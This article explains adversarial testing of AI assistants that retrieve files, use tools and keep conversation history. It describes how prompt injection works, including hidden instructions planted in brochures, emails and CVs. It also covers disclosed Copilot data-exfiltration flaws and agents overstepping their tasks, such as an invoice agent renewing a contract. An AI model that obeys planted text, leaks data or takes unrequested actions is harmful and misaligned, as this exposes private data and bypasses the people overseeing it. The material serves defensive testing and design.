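# Adversarial testing of AI systems that retrieve data, use integrations and hold multi-turn conversations

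## What adversarial testing is and how these AI systems work

Adversarial testing means giving a system difficult, misleading or hostile input to find failures before others do. In artificial intelligence, testers usually apply it to products built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in the text it receives. Early products mostly answered one question at a time. Many now look up documents, operate other software and keep track of long conversations, so testers have to check each of those features as well as the answers.

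Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model to answer from. An integration, or tool, is outside software that the model can call, such as email, a database or a calendar. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls to complete a task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents more briefly as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A multi-turn conversation is an exchange of several messages in which earlier ones influence later answers. A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful output or action, such as a filter, a permission, a refusal or a request for human approval.

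Oversharing and unpredictable behaviour are common failures in such products. A system overshares when it reveals information that the recipient should not have, or that the purpose does not require, even if it had permission to read that information. It behaves unpredictably when it gives materially different or unintended answers, or takes materially different or unintended actions, under the same or nearly the same conditions.

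### A staff assistant as an example

Larkfield is a fictional company that sells and repairs office printers. Its employees use an AI assistant that searches internal files, reads and drafts email, updates support tickets and remembers the conversation. The assistant acts on behalf of the employee who has signed in and can open only what that employee can open. Real products work in much the same way. Microsoft says its 365 Copilot draws on the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to access, and stores each exchange in the user's chat history.

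| Source of text | What the assistant can read | What it can change | Who can put text there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company instructions | All of them, at every request | Nothing | Larkfield's IT team |
| Internal files | Any file the employee can open | Nothing | Staff with editing rights, and outsiders whose documents staff have saved |
| Email | The employee's mailbox | Drafts only; the employee presses send | Anyone who has the address |
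| Support tickets | Tickets and the comments on them | Status, owner and comments, with immediate effect | Customers, through a web form, and support staff |
| The conversation | Earlier messages, answers and tool results | Each turn adds to it | The employee, and through files, emails and tickets everyone above |

Only employees can type to Larkfield's assistant, but customers and strangers can write text that it reads. This is easy to overlook. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that data leakage and hostile prompts "could be less of a concern" for an example medical chatbot because it is for internal use. That is reasonable for a chatbot that reads only what staff type, but it would be a poor guide to Larkfield's assistant.

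### The path of one request

Suppose Priya, who works in customer support, asks the assistant what Larkfield promised a customer about a late printer, and tells it to mark the customer's ticket as waiting for a reply.

Before Priya's message reaches the model, an application (the ordinary software that Larkfield runs around the model) assembles a longer text. This text starts with the operator instructions, often called the system prompt, in which the IT team has set out the assistant's role and limits. The application also adds descriptions of the available tools, which become part of the system message, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*. Priya's message comes after that.

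The application then searches the files that Priya can open and adds the passages that look relevant, such as the delivery policy and someone's notes from a phone call. Microsoft calls this step grounding. In other designs, the model calls a search tool partway through its work. Anthropic reports that developers increasingly supplement the older method with this one.

So far the model has been given the policy and the notes but not the ticket, and it cannot open the ticket system itself. It can, however, produce a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, in this case the ticket number. The application's code carries out the call and sends the result, usually a plain string of text, back to the model in a second request. As OpenAI describes it, this request also contains the tool definitions, the original prompt and the model's tool call.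 The model can then answer or produce another call. For Priya, it produces one more, to change the ticket's status, and then writes its answer.

Before executing the model's call, the application can check it, refuse it or ask a person to approve it, which matters a good deal for testing. The product can also intervene after the model has finished. In Copilot, Microsoft runs further data lookups, responsible-AI checks, and security, compliance and privacy reviews before the answer reaches the user.

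A minute later Priya writes, "Draft her an apology." The model has kept nothing from the first exchange. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its interface as stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI also treats each request as independent and has developers resend the earlier messages. The resent history lets the model work out who "her" is, but it also means that the customer's ticket, with whatever the customer wrote in it, can accompany every later message in the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, some applications replace it with a summary. Some agents also write notes to storage outside the conversation and read them back later.

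At each of these steps the model receives a single body of text. Anthropic calls this the context and defines it as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) available to the model when it produces output. Labels may mark which part came from the operator and which from a document, but the labels are part of the context too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, while the model only predicts the next token and draws no inherent line between instructions and data. Developers try to add such a line by training models to give real instructions priority or by marking outside content as data. David C thinks these measures make a successful attack less likely, but doubts that anyone will ever remove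 the problem entirely.

Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, a user writes a message intended to override the system's instructions or safeguards. A harmless example is an employee telling Larkfield's assistant to drop its rule about sticking to work and write a limerick. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the system reads, such as a document, an email or a web page. For example, a supplier's brochure might contain a line telling any AI that summarises it to mention the weather. IMDA advises testing for both, since a filter on users' messages may not catch an instruction that arrives inside a file.

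### How adversarial tests differ from ordinary ones

Before release, Larkfield's developers would run functional tests, which check that the product does what they intend on the input they expect. For example, they would check that the right ticket changes to the right status and that a search for the delivery policy finds it. IMDA presents safety testing as a complement to functional testing.

Adversarial testing differs from standard evaluation largely in how testers choose the input. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* contrasts standard evaluation data, which should resemble what the product will encounter in use, with adversarial data, which testers select because it could produce a bad result. The failure rate in an adversarial test therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will see the failure. Google also includes queries that look innocent but touch on something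 sensitive, such as health or money, so the input need not be malicious. At Larkfield, for example, a manager might ask, with no ill intent, why a colleague was away last month.

A single pass is also weaker evidence than it is in conventional software testing, because a language model's output is probabilistic. The same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers have to repeat cases that a conventional test would run once.

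Adversarial tests can be fixed or exploratory. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring them. IMDA compares it to an exam, with a question paper, a grading scale and a grader, which may be a simple rule, another language model or a person. Because every product gets the same test cases, a benchmark is good for comparing two models, or two versions of one product. It covers the failures its writers thought of, but can still miss rare ones. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, with 99.99 per cent confidence, takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. That figure looks too low. If the failures are independent, 10,000 prompts give only about a 63 per cent chance of seeing one, and 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000 prompts.

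Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs explore freely and adapt to what the system does. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from military war games, where red teams looked at a plan as the enemy would and searched for its weak points, to cybersecurity, where they simulate break-ins. A red teamer can follow up an odd answer, which isn't possible in a benchmark that just runs through a list of questions. Programs can do this too, with one model writing messages and adjusting them based on the target's replies. Usage of the term varies a little. IMDA, for instance, also counts simulating ordinary, well-meaning users as red teaming, and leaves attacks on the wider technical system to cybersecurity teams.

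Testers often use both public benchmarks and prompts written for the system being tested. When the British company Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks scams and dubious claims, it started with public benchmarks, including 300 cases from one and 100 from another. It then used 386 prompts that people had written for CheckMate. According to IMDA, the purpose-made tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. IMDA does not give failure counts for the two sets, so it is unclear how much their results differed.

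Basic safeguard testing is the minimum set of checks before release that safeguards hold under ordinary use and simple hostile use. Larkfield might confirm that the assistant declines a plain request for a colleague's medical note, that it still explains the sick-leave policy, and that it cannot alter a ticket the employee has no right to edit. IMDA has a similar idea, baseline safety and reliability, which a product reaches when its results meet thresholds that the organisation has set. IMDA rejects any universal threshold because a medical diagnosis product needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. It recommends a small set of simple tests even for risks that seem minor, such as leakage from an internal product.

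All of these can be output tests, which judge the whole system from outside. Component testing examines one part to find the cause of a failure. IMDA lists the parts as the input and output filters, the system prompt, the external knowledge store and the model. A tester can run one part in isolation, or switch it off and see how the rest behave. IMDA recommends some component testing even when the output looks fine, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, Larkfield's assistant might state the correct holiday allowance even though its search returned the canteen menu. The next employee, whose answer is harder to guess, would then get a wrong one.

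### Testing the model and testing the product

A company that builds on somebody else's model can often consult the developer's own safety tests. The results describe the model, but the developer ran the tests without Larkfield's instructions, files, permissions or ticket system, so the product may be safer or less safe than they suggest. The model may produce something harmful that the product's output filter catches. Or the model may correctly summarise the documents it received while the product leaks salaries because somebody set the wrong permissions on a folder, an error that testing the model alone would miss.

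The best-known account of this distinction is Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). It reviews more than 80 operations, which covered over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The paper divides the products into models, typically available through a cloud service, and systems, which build models into assistants, plugins and other applications. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. The launch of Bing Chat in February 2023 marked the turn towards products that connect a language model to tools, databases and outside sources.

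Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks that work on a bare model may not work on a finished product, and that a team that ignores the filters, databases and cloud resources around the model will probably miss flaws that a real attacker could use. In one operation, their team combined several handwritten injections, none of them mathematically sophisticated, and got an application to run code that extracted private user data. In another, the flaw had little to do with AI. It was in an outdated version of a common media library used by a video-processing product, and an attacker could potentially have used it to reach internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore prioritize simple techniques and attacks on the whole system over methods that use a model's internal mathematics to compute a hostile input. Those methods take a lot of computation and usually need access that commercial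 products do not offer.

They also advise starting from the damage that could occur and working backwards to the ways of causing it. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and the risks differ only because the product is used in a different setting. For each finding, the team records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In one of their examples, which would fit Larkfield with little change, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and an assistant summarising the mailbox includes a malicious link in its summary. The scammer never uses the assistant directly. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data, and the impact depends on where the link leads.

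The actor can also be somebody who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it, and they criticize most safety research for assuming an attacker. In their own operations, they held conversations in the role of a user in distress and tested an image generator for gender bias. They sent the generator each prompt 50 times because a single image would have revealed little about its tendency.

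They separate red teaming from benchmarking because a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined, though a red team's discoveries can be used to build new benchmarks. They built a toolkit, PyRIT, to automate attacks and scoring at a scale people could not manage by hand. They still want people to set priorities, assess specialist subjects such as medicine, and make judgements that depend on culture or emotion. They expect the work to continue indefinitely, because repeated rounds of testing and repair can raise the cost of an attack but never bring the risk to zero.

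This is a company's account of its own work, and it presents lessons and five case studies without counting how often each kind of flaw occurred. It is good evidence that serious failures arise outside the model, but gives little indication of how common they are. It also describes products from before the end of 2024, when fewer products acted through tools. The habit it criticises seems to have lasted. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate datasets for red teaming, and found that the practitioners' way of thinking about risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Twenty-two interviews cannot establish how widespread this is, but prompts written with no particular product in mind would not cover Larkfield's mailboxes or who can write to them.

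## Why retrieval, integrations and conversation history raise the risk

Larkfield's assistant reads text that strangers can write, opens private records, changes tickets without waiting for approval, and carries what it has read into the next message. Each of these features raises the risk for a different reason, and a team deciding what to test needs to consider each one separately. It also helps to distinguish likelihood (how often something goes wrong) from severity (how much damage it does).

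IMDA sorts its risk factors by severity and likelihood. The severity factors are high-stakes subjects such as health, effects on vulnerable people, use by the public rather than staff, and connections to other systems, through which the damage from a successful attack could spread. The likelihood factors are weak human oversight, more output than anyone can review carefully, open-ended user input, complex tasks, and fine-tuning (further training), which can weaken a model's safeguards. The list is for rating risks as high, medium or low. It has no weights, so Larkfield could not use it to calculate how much a mailbox adds to the assistant's risk.

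Some of the factors affect both likelihood and severity. IMDA counts connected systems only towards severity, but a connection to a mailbox also brings in text from anyone who has the address, which makes an attack more likely. IMDA also defines open-endedness by what users can enter. If Larkfield replaced the chat box with a single "Summarise this ticket" button, employees could no longer type anything, but the customer's text in the ticket would be as open-ended as before.

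### More sources of untrusted text

Each new source of untrusted text, meaning text that the organisation did not write and has not checked, mainly makes failure more likely. It gives attackers another place to plant instructions and can introduce honest mistakes, such as a customer's muddled account of a phone call. The severity of a failure depends mostly on what else the assistant can reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that retrieved documents and tool results can shape an agent's behaviour "as directly as user instructions".

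The underlying weakness is that AI systems do not separate instructions from data. David C explains how unusual this is by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to many databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters SQL where a website expects ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

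Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which gives a database a separate channel for data. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications, and a candidate who hides an instruction to approve him in his CV. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but to the model it is more text to continue from. Even marking the CV as outside material does not give the model a separate channel for data.

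David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because he considers 95 per cent a failing grade in web security. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one got through would be about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. Twenty versions of the same idea might all fail together, while an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the calculation suggests.

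### Access to private data

The more private data an assistant can reach, the more a successful injection can expose. Access to private data also makes oversharing more likely when nobody is attacking. For example, a model that has just retrieved the payroll spreadsheet can reveal a colleague's salary in answer to a careless question. Loose file permissions increase this risk.

An attack is dangerous because the person who wrote the text is not the person whose access the assistant is using. A Larkfield customer cannot open another customer's ticket, but the assistant can when it is working for Priya. If the customer's text steers the assistant, the customer in effect uses Priya's access. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. They can usually fix the problem in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations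 to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix. He thinks a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Reviewing an agent's output may not protect the data it has already read. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who must approve each reply can stop a bad one from going out, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and their contents may still leak through another permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what an agent reads and what it can send.

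### The ability to act

Mistakes can be more severe when an assistant can act, because they can change a record, move money or send a message. David C suggests assessing severity by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. For Larkfield's ticket tool, the attacker might close every open complaint.

Autonomy, the freedom to act without a person's approval, also raises the likelihood of harm, as IMDA notes. A person who reads a draft can catch an error before it does any harm, but if nobody reads it, every error takes effect. Errors are also more likely in longer tasks, even when some agents notice and correct their own. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, to take a hypothetical figure, it will make at least one error in about 18 per cent of tasks with ten independent steps, even though each step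 looks reliable when tested alone.

An agent with integrations can overstep its task even when no attacker is involved. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes a company's invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoices can go through. Every individual permission may allow the payment, because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably have asked a manager, and conventional software would have stopped because its rules did not cover the case.

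OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. This is useful to know before testing begins. At Larkfield, it differs between email, which an employee has to send, and tickets, where changes take effect immediately.

A stricter approach, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to limit a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Larkfield's assistant could do only what a customer could do while that customer's ticket was in its context. This would remove most of what an attacker gains by planting an instruction in a ticket, but it would also stop the assistant from combining the ticket with internal notes, which is what Priya asked it to do.

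Human approval reduces usefulness less, but its value depends on how attentive the reviewers are. An employee who approves 200 drafts a day is a weaker safeguard than one who approves five. IMDA points out that a large volume of output leads to lapses, excessive trust in the machine and decisions made while tired, even when a person is nominally in charge.

### Errors and manipulation that persist

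The application resends the conversation with every request, so a false statement in the second message can influence any later response. This makes later failures more likely, because the model is working from false information, and more severe, because one error can affect several answers and actions before anyone notices.

Suppose the notes from a phone call say that Larkfield will consider a refund, but the assistant tells Priya that Larkfield has promised one. She asks it to draft an apology and then a comment on the ticket, and both repeat the error. A week later, another employee asks about the same customer in a new conversation. The assistant retrieves the comment, which looks like a record written by staff. The error would stay in the ticket even if Priya's conversation were deleted.

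Manipulation can persist in the same way, and can last longer when an assistant saves notes for later conversations. OpenAI lists this among the failures to test for, calls it context and memory poisoning, and warns that the harmful influence can carry over between tasks or users. An attack can also continue after the user closes the chat. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), researchers at the security company Varonis demonstrated this with an attack that began with one click and extracted a user's name, location and details of events from the user's Copilot chat history. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

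### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison, a software developer who coined the term prompt injection, argues that three of these features are especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the system to send the private data out. This kind of theft fails if any of the three features is missing.

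The outward channel is the easiest of the three to overlook because it may not look like a way to send messages. A web address can contain data, so a product may leak information by loading an image or offering the user a link. Willison cites 17 demonstrations of the problem from 2023 to 2025 in well-known products, including ChatGPT, Slack, Google Bard and Amazon Q. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that leaked the data. This prevents that particular theft, but the model can still follow planted instructions. It also doesn't protect people who connect tools from different suppliers themselves, since no single supplier controls the combination. His list is one person's collection of researchers' reports, so it is good evidence that the weakness is widespread but little evidence of how often criminals exploit it. Willison was still applying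 the idea to new products in 2026.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not operate without supervision, such as human approval. The third property is broader than Willison's outward channel because it also includes changes inside the organisation, such as editing a ticket.

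Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like Larkfield's. A spam message contains instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The developers could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keep sensitive data away from it, or let it send messages only to known recipients unless a person has checked them. Any one of these limits would stop the attack, provided that ordinary software enforces it, so that the protection does not depend on the model recognising a trick.

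The rule is valuable because it is easy to apply, but it is also easy to overestimate the protection it gives. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the accompanying diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe" and only the combination of all three "Danger". Meta, however, writes that satisfying the rule is not enough to protect against an agent's mistakes, invented facts or excessive privileges, or against less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

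An agent with any two of the properties can still cause harm. One that reads outsiders' text and can change records might damage those records without revealing anything private. The rule would cover Larkfield's developers only if they had classed the ticket system as sensitive. An agent that has private data and can act, but receives no untrusted input, can still behave like the one that tried to renew the subscription. An agent that reads private data and untrusted text but takes no action can still give its user a false answer.

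A false answer can cause harm even if no confidential data leaks. CREX, a start-up described by IMDA, has a platform that estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices, electricity bills and purchase records. One of the risks CREX identified was that somebody might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions, which would mislead the people and AI booking systems that rely on the report.

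Private data can also reach the wrong people without leaving the organisation. According to HackerNoobTips (2026), a tutorial site, Meta confirmed in March 2026 that an internal agent had posted bad advice on a company forum without a person's approval. The advice set off events that exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. The site mentions no attacker or transfer to an outside server. It is a weak source for the details, but the sequence is plausible, and a test that checked only for data leaving the company would have missed it.

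Meta applies its limit within a session and treats a fresh context as a new start. It also lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the attack's path. But an agent that saves notes from untrusted pages in one session and reads them in the next carries the untrusted text over. Each session might satisfy the rule on its own, even though the two together have all three properties.

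### The combination in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot reads an employee's mail, files and chats, and it has had several features that could contact outside servers. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that this combination could leak data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) described a flaw found by Ravia's team at Aim Security. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another, found at Varonis. Varonis also found CoSnitch, which TechRadar covered in August 2026 in *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more flaws on 3 December 2026. It came from the Aim Security team, whose company Cato Networks had bought by then.

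| Flaw and date of disclosure | What an attacker could obtain | Features that combined | Fixed? | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Anything in Copilot's context, including chat history, emails and files | Retrieval of outside email; automatic loading of web content | Yes | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Emails, login codes, meeting details and files | A link that opens a search; retrieval; loading of images | Yes | None at disclosure |
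| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Sensitive data | Links; memory that persists | Yes | Unclear |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Confidential work data | Retrieval of outside email; image display, file creation or code running | Yes, all three | None known to Cato |

EchoLeak was a zero-click flaw, meaning the victim did not have to open the attacker's email or click on anything. The victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that caused it to retrieve the email. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025, then waited for the fix before publishing the details in June.

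Ravia calls the underlying failure a scope violation. Text from outside the organisation led the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. Only employees could use Copilot, so an assessment based on who can type to it would have rated it as an internal product. Several recommended safeguards failed, including a filter meant to detect injected instructions. A company testing its own installation might have found the flaw, but as far as the team knew, its administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

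SearchLeak needed one click on a link, which The Next Web reports led to a genuine Microsoft address that ordinary phishing protection was unlikely to flag. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), the data an attacker could reach included two-factor login codes and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage services, and there was no public evidence of active exploitation when the flaw became known.

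The ratings for SearchLeak are a good reason to assess likelihood and severity separately. Microsoft rated the flaw "critical", The Next Web reports, yet its numerical score was only 6.5, which counts as medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) explains that the score was lower because the attack needs a click. That makes the attack less likely to succeed but does not reduce what the attacker obtains when someone does click, so an organisation that ranks its tests by a single score could put a serious leak too far down the list.

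CoSnitch added persistence through Copilot's long-term memory. TechRadar reports that the researchers planted material there and used malicious links to get around Copilot's safeguards. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

ReLeak is the clearest example of new features adding risk. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that all three attacks began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved, as EchoLeak had. Each attack used a different feature to get the data out: displaying images, creating files or running code. Copilot ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that this documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Testers should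 check that safeguards work as documented.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the one involving code on 17 September, the one involving files on 11 November and the one involving images on 15 November, so the last repair took between 12 and 16 weeks. Faisal reports that the researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That is a fair description of the recurring weakness, but the researchers have an interest in making it because Aim, Cato and Varonis all sell security products. Ravia recommends Aim's safeguards in the same article that announces EchoLeak. Microsoft's repairs are good evidence that the flaws were real.

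The absence of known victims is only partly reassuring, because these attacks used Copilot's normal access and could leave little for the employee to notice. Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that the theft in one attack also escaped the security software on the victim's device. The Copilot cases therefore do not show how often attackers use such flaws. They also do not show whether Copilot is any worse than its competitors, since researchers have examined this widely used product closely and would be expected to find more flaws in it than in an obscure one.

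### Larkfield's assistant at three levels of access

Suppose Larkfield builds its assistant in stages, which makes the effect of each feature easier to see. A supplier sends a brochure containing a hidden instruction for AI assistants to include the prices Larkfield pays other suppliers. An employee saves the brochure without noticing the instruction.

At the first level, the assistant only answers questions, using the company's instructions and whatever employees type. The hidden instruction has no effect unless somebody pastes in the brochure, and even then the assistant has no price list to reveal. It might give a confused answer or disclose some of its own instructions, which would matter if the IT team had put anything confidential in them. The assistant could also give bad advice, but only an employee could act on it.

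At the second level, the assistant also reads files. An attack is more likely because the brochure can now reach the model whenever a search for toner suppliers returns it. An attack could also do more damage because the assistant can read the contracts with other suppliers. Data could still leak even if the assistant shows its answer only to the employee, who may well have permission to read every contract. If the employee has asked for a summary to forward to the supplier, the summary may contain a competitor's prices, and the employee may send it without checking every line. If the chat window loads images from outside addresses, there may also be a channel for leaks that does not depend on the employee, as there was in EchoLeak.

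At the third level, the assistant reads files and sends email by itself. It now has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and it could send the prices to the supplier before anyone at Larkfield saw them. Ordinary errors also become more serious. Suppose two customers named Okafor are both waiting for printers, and an employee asks for an apology to one of them. At the first level, the assistant could write only a general letter. At the second, it might use the wrong customer's repair history, but the employee would have a chance to notice. At the third, it could send one customer the other's address and complaint, and Larkfield could not undo the disclosure.

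The assistant Larkfield uses falls between the second and third levels because it drafts email but employees send it. However, it can also add comments to support tickets, which take effect immediately. If customers can see those comments, the assistant can already send information out of the company. Larkfield's testers would need to find out whether customers can see them before deciding that the approval step on email was enough. A list of what each tool is supposed to do might not tell them, because the people who set up the ticket system may have regarded comments as internal notes.

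### When the same features make answers more accurate

Companies add these features because they are useful, and they can also reduce failures. Ravia, explaining the EchoLeak attack, says that retrieval makes Copilot's answers more relevant and better grounded, meaning more closely based on real documents. A model without access to Larkfield's files could only guess what the company had promised a customer, or say that it did not know.

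Longer conversations can help for a similar reason. IMDA lists ambiguous requests among the complex tasks that make bad output more likely. If the assistant asks which Mr Okafor the employee means, it removes the ambiguity before acting. Conversation history also lets an employee correct a mistake without explaining the whole case again.

The objection holds for wrong answers but not for oversharing, because an accurate answer can still disclose too much. If an employee asks about a colleague's absence, better retrieval makes the assistant more likely to find the medical note and report its contents correctly. A team that measured only accuracy would record this as an improvement. It would have to count disclosures separately to see that the product had become worse at protecting private information.

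Limiting what an assistant can search sometimes keeps most of the benefit with much less of the risk. An assistant that answers questions about holiday allowances needs the staff handbook, which only a few people can edit, but not the mailbox. Restricting its search to the handbook would keep the gain in accuracy for those questions and exclude nearly all text from strangers. Priya's question about the late printer is harder, because the promise may be recorded only in an email from the customer or in somebody's notes. To answer it, Larkfield has to let the assistant read the kind of text that an attacker could write.

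Clarifying questions help only when the assistant recognises that a request is ambiguous and the employee gives the right answer. If the employee picks the wrong Mr Okafor, that choice stays in the conversation, and the apology, the ticket update and any later email may all go to the wrong customer.

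## Testing systems that retrieve documents

When Larkfield's assistant searches the company's files before it answers, a wrong answer can have several causes. The right file may be missing from the index, the search may have missed it, the application may have cut off the relevant sentence, or the model may have misread it. These causes look the same to the employee but need different repairs, so testers check each step as well as the final answer. They also have to repeat refusal tests with documents present, because retrieval can lead a model to answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse.

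### The path from a file to an answer

Suppose an employee asks how long the warranty on an office printer lasts. The application has already built an index by splitting each file into passages, or chunks, and storing them in a form that it can search quickly. Many systems store an embedding of each chunk, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search for "guarantee" can also find "warranty". The application searches the index, selects the few chunks that best match the question and inserts them into the model's context.

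| Step | A possible fault at Larkfield | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | The software cannot read the scanned warranty policy | Whether a new test document becomes searchable, and whether a deleted one disappears |
| Search | The search returns the warranty on ink cartridges | Whether the results are relevant and complete |
| Selection | Last year's policy ranks above this year's | Which version survives the cut |
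| Insertion | The application drops the end of the policy, which has an exception | The exact text that reaches the model |
| Answer | The model writes "three years" when the policy has two | Whether the passages support each claim |

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software-security project, recommends sending a test document through the real indexing process and confirming that the search finds it before checking what the model does with it. Testers who paste the document into the prompt skip indexing and search, and can miss faults there. After correcting or deleting the document, they should also check that the old version has gone from the index and any cache (a store of recent results), as well as from the original folder. The guide also recommends querying the search component without the model, which is especially useful for finding private files that the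 search returns to the wrong person.

Testers usually measure relevance by recall, the share of the needed passages that the search returned, and precision, the share of the returned passages that were needed. Suppose the warranty answer depends on two passages, a general rule and an exception for heavy use. If the search returns five passages, including the rule but not the exception, recall is 50 per cent and precision is 20 per cent. The model could then give an answer that is faithful to the passages it received but wrong for a customer who prints all day.

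IMDA suggests starting with recall, because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages. But *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that better retrieval did not reliably improve answers, possibly because extra evidence makes it harder to pick out the right part. A team that improves its search therefore has to rerun its output tests.

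Both measures are easiest to calculate when testers know which passages the search should have returned. They can write a question from a particular passage and treat that passage as the right result, but this is unreliable when other files contain the same answer, as they often do in a company. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, a benchmark for this kind of collection, with about 500,000 documents from a fictional technology company and 500 questions. They put some files in the wrong folders and made near-copies in which specific facts differed. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, documents averaged 0.83 with their ten nearest neighbours, the same as in a sample of a real company's files, compared with 0.69 for a collection of web pages. A search that does well on public web pages may do poorly on Larkfield's six versions of a warranty policy.

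### Telling a bad search from a bad answer

IMDA compares retrieval to an open-book exam. A student who gets a question wrong may have opened the textbook at the wrong chapter, or found the right chapter and misunderstood or ignored it. To find out which kind of error occurred in a system, testers need a record of what the search returned and what reached the model.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* adds a step between searching and answering, in which the retrieved text is packed into the model's context. It classifies a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if no returned chunk comes from the right source, a packing failure if the evidence is missing from the final context, and a generation failure if the evidence is in the context. If Larkfield's application found the warranty policy but cut off the exception, that would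 be a packing failure, and a better search would not fix it.

*RAGExplorer* (2026) automates a similar diagnosis. The tool runs only the wrong answers through a fixed series of checks and labels each with one main point of failure. Its developers set the threshold for retrieved evidence at 70 per cent instead of 100, because systems can often answer correctly from part of the evidence. Single labels make failures easy to count but can hide a second fault, since an answer that failed at the search step might have been wrong even with a perfect search.

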